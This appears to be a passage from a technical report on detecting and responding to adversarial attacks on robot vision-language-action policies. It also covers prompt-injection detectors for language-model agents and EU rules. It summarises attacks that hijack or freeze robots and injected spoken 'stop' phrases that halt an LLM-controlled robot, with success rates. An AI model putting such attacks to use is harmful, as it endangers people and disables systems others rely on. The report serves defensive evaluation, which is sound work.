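Computing time may be the largest obstacle. With K masks, if the first mask passes, the algorithm runs the policy K + 2 times for one decision: once on the original image, once with the first mask, and K times with a second mask. In the worst case it needs K² + K + 1 runs. With 64 masks, one of the settings in the paper, a certified decision takes between 66 and 4,161 runs. At OpenVLA's speed of about six runs per second, 66 runs take about 11 seconds and 4,161 take more than 11 minutes if done one after another.

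Processing several masked images in parallel would shorten the check, and policies that plan many actions at once make fewer decisions to check. For image classifiers, *CertMask* (2026) replaces two rounds of masking with one, so computation grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. The check would need a similar reduction for robot actions before it could run during fast movement.

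### Training the encoder to ignore patches

Some defences do without an alarm. Xu and colleagues, who introduced the EDPA patch attack, also retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder to resist it. If E₀ is the original encoder, E the new one, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch, training minimises

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term of the encoder's training loss keeps the features of clean images close to those the rest of the policy was trained on, and the second pushes the features of a patched image towards those of the clean image. The rest of the policy stays unchanged. New patches are introduced throughout training so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one design.

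These are OpenVLA's success rates before and after the training. UADA patches were not part of it:

| Suite | No patch | EDPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% → 82.1% | 0.0% → 60.6% | 1.1% → 34.6% |
| Object | 88.0% → 82.7% | 0.0% → 41.4% | 7.5% → 41.2% |
| Goal | 73.1% → 77.2% | 0.0% → 26.1% | 1.4% → 8.4% |
| Long | 51.9% → 51.0% | 0.0% → 8.8% | 0.4% → 2.6% |

The training lowers clean success by about 1.5 points on average. Under attack, it helps a good deal on Spatial and Object tasks, but the robot still fails most Goal tasks and nearly all Long ones. Average success under EDPA is 34%, compared with 62% for VPC in a separate test by Wang, Xu and Li.

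Repeating this training for every new task takes a lot of resources, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tried to reuse its result. They subtracted a policy's original encoder parameters from its robust ones and added the resulting update, Δ, to the encoder of a policy for a different task. Their method, SN-TRV, combines updates from several tasks.

Averaging the updates makes the result too small when they point in different directions. For example, the average of two perpendicular updates of length 1 has a length of about 0.71. SN-TRV keeps the direction of the average but rescales it to the average length of the original updates. In the main experiment, this meant multiplying the averaged update by 1.35.

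With EDPA patches on both cameras of OpenVLA-OFT, the combined update raised success from 22.2% to 95.4% on Goal and from 10.0% to 79.4% on Long. When the researchers recomputed the patches against the protected policies, success fell to 81.2% and 46.6%. These lower figures better indicate how the defence performs against an attacker who adapts to it.

The update protects only against attacks that its original training covered. Under AGSD, an attack that redirects the model's attention, OpenVLA had success rates of 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long with updates from EDPA training, compared with 71.8% and 43.2% with updates from a different training method.

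Zhang, Yang and colleagues also ran π0 on a real arm with printed EDPA patches, using four tasks and 100 trials per task in each condition. Average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with one. SN-TRV raised success with the patch to 45.8%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Training on the target task itself gave 48.5%, and the 2.7-point difference between the two is small enough to be chance.

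This is good evidence of transfer between tasks, but the update can't move to a different architecture. Adding two encoders' parameters makes sense only if each parameter has the same role in both, so the researchers required the same architecture and starting parameters, and computed separate updates for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. On Long, clean success fell by less than a point for OpenVLA-OFT but by about five points for π0.

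### When stopping is safe

Stopping is a good response when the robot can hold still without harm and someone can soon deal with the cause. An arm with an empty gripper above a table usually meets both conditions. Stopping early can also let the robot finish the task later. In Wu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT recovered much more often when they removed the patch sooner, and a person who takes down the patch and restarts the robot could get much of the same benefit.

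For other machines, stopping is dangerous. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a vehicle that stops suddenly and causes a collision, an interrupted surgical procedure and a disrupted production line. These machines need a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling over or lowering a load, that doesn't depend on the camera image that set off the alarm.

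Stopping the robot also fails when that is what the attacker wants, even if the detector correctly recognises the attack. *FreezeVLA* describes small changes to every pixel of an image that make a policy output "do nothing" or end its action sequence. These changes worked in 95.4% of tests on OpenVLA and 59.8% on π0.

An automatic stop can make the attacker's job easier. Horiba and colleagues' UADA probe flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise. If that alarm stopped the robot, anyone could disable the robot with a printout of noise, without model access or optimisation. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable instead of taking control of it. VPC is less exposed to this attack because its designers set the threshold to ignore most noise patches.

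Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied the same problem with spoken warnings. They added short safety phrases to the audio transcript of a simulated household robot controlled by a vision-language model. The phrase "Robot must stop immediately" stopped the robot in 33.9% of single-phrase tests, averaged over four models and all defences. They also tried seven system prompts, some with instructions to distrust audio or check it against the camera. Every prompt that reduced false stops also reduced the response to real hazards. In some cases where a stop was prevented, the robot instead gave false alerts or repeated acknowledgements, which still kept it from working.

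A detector's threshold involves a similar trade-off, but independent evidence can ease it. In the audio tests, the warning "small child approaching workspace" stopped the robot only 2.0% of the time, probably because the camera images showed no child. "Thermal runaway detected in motor", which can't be checked from camera images, stopped it 10.9% of the time. A robot could compare a visual alarm with its joint readings or a second camera before stopping. This works only if the attacker can't also influence the second source.

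Safety systems can block a task without any false signal. *Not an Accident* (2026) describes an attacker who gives a humanoid robot an additional, legitimate goal, which leads it into a position where its own safety filter stops it from finishing the original task. An adversarial-example detector wouldn't help, because nobody has altered the input.

Handing control to a person avoids some of these problems, since an operator can recognise a sticker and guide the robot around it. But the robot has to stay safe until the operator responds, and it has to signal that it needs help. *FreezeVLA* warns that people can mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task.

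False alarms also limit how many robots one person can supervise. At six frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.71% produces about 153 flagged frames an hour. If these came in runs of ten, the operator would still get about 15 requests an hour from each robot. An attacker could trigger many more, so a handover needs a limit on repeated alarms and a safe state for robots waiting for the operator.

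## How should a deployer weigh detection against preserved usefulness?

A defence is worth running if it saves more tasks during attacks than it spoils the rest of the time. That depends on how often attacks happen, which laboratory tests can't measure. But a deployer can use test results to calculate how common attacks would have to be for the defence to break even, and compare that figure with a rough estimate of how common they really are. In one set of tests, VPC on OpenVLA breaks even when about 4% of attempts are attacked. Feature damping on SmolVLA breaks even at about 77%. Both figures are very uncertain.

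### A formula for expected success

Let p be the share of attempts that someone attacks. Let F be the share of clean attempts in which the detector raises an alarm, and D the share of attacked attempts in which it does. These rates are for whole attempts, so they differ from the rates per frame that most papers report. The policy has four success rates:

| | No response | Response |
|---|---|---|
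| Clean attempt | Sc | Rc |
| Attacked attempt | Sa | Ra |

The expected success rate with the defence is

(1 − p)[(1 − F)·Sc + F·Rc] + p[D·Ra + (1 − D)·Sa]

Without the defence it is (1 − p)·Sc + p·Sa. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the change that the defence makes:

p·D·(Ra − Sa) − (1 − p)·F·(Sc − Rc)

Call D·(Ra − Sa) the gain, which is how much the defence raises success on attacked attempts, and F·(Sc − Rc) the loss, which is how much it lowers success on clean ones. If both are positive, the change is zero when

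p = loss / (loss + gain)

and the defence helps whenever attacks are more common than that.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of clean attempts and 10% of attacked ones, and its detector flags 90% of attacked attempts and 5% of clean ones. When an attempt is flagged, the system masks part of the image, which changes the success rate to 85% for clean attempts and 60% for attacked ones. On average, this lowers success on clean attempts by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 percentage points and raises it on attacked attempts by 0.9 × 50 = 45 points. The detector therefore improves overall success if more than 0.25/45.25 of attempts, or about one in 180, are attacked.

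If the robot instead stops permanently at every alarm, both success rates after an alarm are zero. The loss rises to 4.5 points, and the gain becomes −9 points because some of the attacked attempts would have succeeded if the robot had carried on. Stopping therefore lowers the success rate no matter how common attacks are, so the only reason to do it is to prevent harm.

The formula assumes that attempts with a false alarm are otherwise typical. If false alarms mostly occur in cluttered scenes where the policy would have failed anyway, the true loss is smaller than the formula gives. Researchers can avoid this assumption by running the complete defence and measuring the loss and gain directly as differences in task success.

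### Two measured cases

Horiba and colleagues measured both differences for SmolVLA with feature damping, and Wang, Xu and Li measured them for OpenVLA with VPC, which masks image cells after an alarm. The OpenVLA row uses the LIBERO-Goal suite, and each arrow runs from no defence to defence:

| Policy and attack | Clean success | Attacked success | Loss | Gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
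| SmolVLA, UADA patch appearing ten times | 41.4% → 36.6% | 6.2% → 7.6% | 4.8 | 1.4 | 77% |
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack patch | 68% → 65% | 1% → 70% | 3 | 69 | 4% |

The SmolVLA figures are at least comparable with each other, because both tests used a damping strength of 0.25. But if 77% of attempts were under attack, SmolVLA would complete only 14% of its tasks with or without the defence, which is a bigger problem for a deployer than the choice of detector.

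For OpenVLA, Goal is the least favourable of the four suites because it is the only one in which VPC lowered clean success. In the other three, clean success stayed the same or rose by one or two points, so the average loss is zero and the defence would be worth using at any attack rate.

The break-even share also depends on how harmful the attack is. Averaged over the four suites, VPC lowered π0's clean success by 0.25 points. It raised success under VLA-Hijack by 68 points, so the break-even share is about 0.4%. EDPA does much less damage to π0, and VPC raised success under that attack by 10.75 points. With the same clean loss, the break-even share is about 2.3%.

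### Sampling error

SmolVLA's loss and gain could each be zero, given their standard errors of 3.1 and 1.6 points. If the true loss is zero, any real gain justifies the defence, but if the true gain is zero, the defence is never justified. These data do not show with 95% confidence that the defence raises or lowers expected success at any value of p, so the 77% is a very uncertain best guess.

The OpenVLA result is firmer because the gain is so large, at 69 points on the Goal suite (standard error 4.7). The loss there is 3 points, with a standard error of 6.7 because each condition had only 100 attempts. Nearly all the uncertainty in the break-even share comes from the loss, and the share could be anything from zero to about 19%. Pooling the four suites gives a loss of zero (standard error 3.2 points) and lowers the upper limit to about 10%.

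So VPC would almost certainly help a robot that faced this patch in a fifth of its attempts. Most deployers expect far fewer attacks, so even a small loss in performance when there is no attack matters a great deal. Researchers would need about 2,000 attempts in each condition to show that a three-point loss is not due to chance.

As attacks get rarer, a defence must spoil fewer clean attempts to be worth using. If one attempt in 1,000 is attacked and the defence raises the success rate on attacked attempts by 60 percentage points, the benefit across all attempts is 0.06 points. The defence then helps overall only if it spoils fewer than about six clean attempts in 10,000. Measuring a loss that small by comparing success rates would take several million attempts per condition.

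Estimating the false-alarm rate separately from the harm each false alarm does to the task requires much less testing. If every false alarm made the task fail, then with OpenVLA's clean success rate of 68%, false alarms would have to occur in fewer than about 0.09% of clean attempts. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,400 clean attempts without a single alarm. If a false alarm lowered the chance of success by only five percentage points, the limit would be 1.2% of clean attempts, and about 250 without an alarm would be enough. A milder response to alarms therefore reduces both the harm from false alarms and the amount of testing needed.

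### Most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Horiba and colleagues' probe flagged 82% of attacked frames and 0.39% of clean frames on π0.5 when the patch appeared three times. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is attacked in real use. Then a million frames contain:

| | Number of frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 82 |
| Clean | 999,900 | about 3,900 |

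Only 82 of about 3,980 alarms (2%) are real. In the experiment, 93% of the alarms were real because the patch was visible in roughly 6% of frames. The detector is the same in both calculations, so a paper's precision figure doesn't apply to a deployer with a different attack rate.

For half of its alarms to be real at this attack rate, the detector would have to keep catching 82% of attacked frames while flagging only about one clean frame in 12,000. At six frames per second, that is one false alarm every 34 minutes.

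A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. This removes isolated errors but not runs of them. It also delays the response, and Wu and colleagues' tests of recovery after a patch suggest that even a second or two of delay can cause many tasks to fail.

Whether a 2% hit rate is acceptable depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If it masks a few image cells for one frame, 49 needless responses for each useful one may do no visible harm, as VPC's results suggest. But an operator called for every alarm would soon start to ignore them.

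### When one failure is worse than another

A collision and a missed grasp both count as failed attempts in the success rate, but a deployer usually cares much more about the collision.

To allow for this, let B be the average harm that a response prevents when the attack is real, and C the average harm it causes when the alarm is false. If a share r of alarms are real, responding is worthwhile when r·B > (1 − r)·C, or

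B / C > (1 − r) / r

With 2% of alarms real, a response has to prevent about 48 times as much harm as a false alarm causes.

Suppose a robot stops at every alarm, and there are 48 false alarms for each real one. If an abandoned task or missed grasp counts as 1 unit of harm and a collision as 100, the needless stops cause 48 units of harm for each real attack detected. If every ignored attack led to a collision, stopping would prevent 99 units (100 for the collision minus 1 for the abandoned task), so the robot should stop even though 98% of its stops would be needless. If one ignored attack in ten led to a collision and the others to a missed grasp, stopping would prevent an average of only 9.9 units. The robot should then carry on, or the deployer should raise the threshold until more of the alarms are real.

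The same reasoning determines the threshold. In the example of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images at the start of the report, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the detection rate from 70% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. The lower threshold is better when

p × 0.20 × B > (1 − p) × 0.09 × C

If 1% of images are attacked, this requires B to be at least 45 times C. If 10% are attacked, B needs to be only about 4 times C. A robot that handles glassware near people might therefore use the lower threshold, while one that sorts parcels behind a fence might use the higher one, even if both use the same detector and policy.

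Published results can't be used to determine B for a robot policy because they report task success but not the kind of failure. A deployer has to record collisions, drops and harmless misses separately during testing. C depends on whether the robot can stop safely.

Also, p isn't fixed the way the rate of bad weather is. An attacker can choose the moment when a collision would do the most damage, which raises B. If the attacker's aim is to stop the robot, stopping does harm even when the attack is real. Calculating the break-even share for several kinds of attacker is safer than relying on one average.

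### Why an old threshold can fail

In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) give an extreme example of scores that keep a high AUROC but move away from the threshold. They trained a small detector on an image classifier's internal activations, using strong FGSM attacks, and tested it on a much weaker PGD attack. AUROC was 0.999, but accuracy at the standard threshold of 0.5 was 50.4%, about the same as guessing.

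The detector gave almost every image a score near zero. About 99% of the clean images scored between 0.000001 and 0.001, and more than 99% of the missed attacks scored above 0.001. Sterneck and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 0.001 would have classified over 99% of the images correctly. Setting the threshold to flag 1% of clean images would have given about the same value without requiring any attacked images.

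That experiment changed the attack but not the architecture. In a more recent case where the architecture did change, GraphRectify had an AUROC of 0.877 but an accuracy of only 70.8% at a threshold of 0.5. If clean and attacked scores followed bell curves of equal width, a better threshold could raise the accuracy to about 79%. The threshold may therefore account for a good part of the errors, although this is a rough estimate from averages over many runs.

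A new threshold doesn't always solve the problem. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested detectors that look for malicious instructions in text. One of them, Sheltron, can also take the user's request as an input, though its documentation doesn't describe this use. Adding the request raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91, but with the threshold reset each time to give 1% false alarms, the detection rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no deployer would accept, and here the improvement came at higher false-alarm rates. Liu changed the input rather than the architecture, but the same thing could happen when a detector moves to a new model.

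### Setting a new threshold from clean attempts

A deployer should set the threshold for a new policy using clean attempts by that policy in the setting where it will be used. Counting attempts is safer than counting frames, because errors on neighbouring frames aren't independent.

A simple way to set the threshold is to record the highest detector score in each of 99 clean attempts and use the largest. If the next clean attempt takes place under the same conditions, each of the 100 attempts is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the new one has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. Using the second-largest value gives a 2% chance, and so on. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but it fails if the lighting, the camera or the tasks change.

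By this reasoning, small calibration sets can't support strict limits on false alarms. Horiba and colleagues' development set contained 20 clean attempts. Even setting the threshold at the highest of 20 scores gives a false-alarm rate of nearly 5% per attempt. Their 2% limit was per frame, which is easier to estimate but can still be exceeded. The probe for the gripper picture flagged 9.45% of clean test frames, almost five times the limit, assuming they applied the same limit to that probe.

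The false-alarm rate can also vary between tasks when the policy stays the same. At the threshold that Wang, Xu and Li chose for VPC on OpenVLA, it was 0% on LIBERO-Object and 2.8% on LIBERO-Spatial. On π0, it was 0% on both suites and 3.0% on LIBERO-Long. A deployer who gives a robot longer or more varied tasks should check the rate again.

A deployer can set the false-alarm rate using clean data, but needs attacks computed on the new policy to measure how many the detector will catch at the new threshold.

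### What to test after changing the policy

The following tests supply every term in the formula and also help to locate the fault if the defence fails:

1. Collect clean attempts with the new policy. Set the threshold on one part of them and check the false-alarm rate on the rest.
2. Measure clean success with and without the defence. The difference is the loss.
3. Attack the new policy with no defence, using patches computed on that policy as well as patches carried over from the old one. Include a random patch of the same size. If success hardly falls, the attack can't show whether the defence works.
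4. Repeat the attacks with the defence on. The difference is the gain. At least one attack should target the policy and the detector together.
5. Run the response on every frame of clean attempts. This shows how much harm false alarms could do if they were constant.
6. Attack the policy again with oracle detection, to see what the response could achieve with a perfect detector.

Researchers often leave out the last two tests, although neither requires a new attack or a new detector. The results point to different repairs:

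| Result | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked success is much higher with oracle detection than with the real detector | Missed attacks or late alarms | The detector or its threshold |
| Attacked success stays low with oracle detection | A response that doesn't help this policy | The response |
| Clean success falls, and the always-on response does serious harm | False alarms | The threshold, or a milder response |
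| The always-on response costs little and helps under attack | None | Possibly remove the detector and keep the response on |

SmolVLA with feature damping is in the second row. The last row describes what adversarial training of the image encoder aims for.

Running each condition from the same starting positions and with the same random seed gives a more precise estimate of how much the defence reduces task success. If the defence does nothing until an alarm, a clean attempt without an alarm has the same outcome with and without it, so only attempts with alarms can differ. If the defence turns seven successes into failures and three failures into successes in 500 clean attempts, the loss is 4/500, or 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of √10/500, or about 0.6 points. With two separate samples of 500, the standard error would be about 3 points. This gain in precision depends on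 a simulator that repeats exactly, so it is largely unavailable on a physical robot.

A deployer should decide in advance what result would rule out the defence. Otherwise they may keep adjusting the threshold or the response to a detection until one test suite looks good, and the smallest of several noisy measurements of lost task performance usually underestimates the true loss.

### The same trade-off in language-model agents

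Researchers who study agents that read emails and web pages have measured this trade-off more often than robotics researchers have. The attack there is prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads, and the usual response to an alarm is to discard the text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on GPT-4o with the AgentDojo benchmark. The detector cut the attacker's success from 58% to 8%, but task completion fell from 83% to 41% without an attack and from 50% to 21% with one. If 1% of tasks were under attack, the detector would be worthwhile only if one successful attack did as much harm as about 83 failed tasks. A second defence, which removes only the suspicious part of the text, cut the attacker's success to zero and kept completion at 74% without an attack and 69% with one, which lowers the break-even point to about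 15 failed tasks. Stronger attacks later succeeded against this defence in 30% of tests on one part of the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors with each of four language models. Two of them reduced completion to below 12% on every model even without an attack. The third, Prompt Guard 2, left GPT-4o's completion intact on clean tasks but cut it from 56% to 21% under attack, because discarding the text also discarded information the agent needed. Liu found that false-alarm rates carried over between two agent benchmarks much better than detection rates did, which is another reason to test detection again after any change.

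### Official guidance

Official documents call for detection but don't set a standard for it. NIST AI 100-2, the US standards agency's voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning, cites the work of Carlini and Wagner and of Tramèr and treats detecting adversarial examples as about as hard as defending against them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that include adversarial examples, but it sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms. The article doesn't apply yet. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay covers Article 15 because it applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter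 III, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 15 is in the second. The technical standards that would fill in the details are also late, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the dates, also amends the EU's machinery regulation, so a robot maker needs to check both laws.
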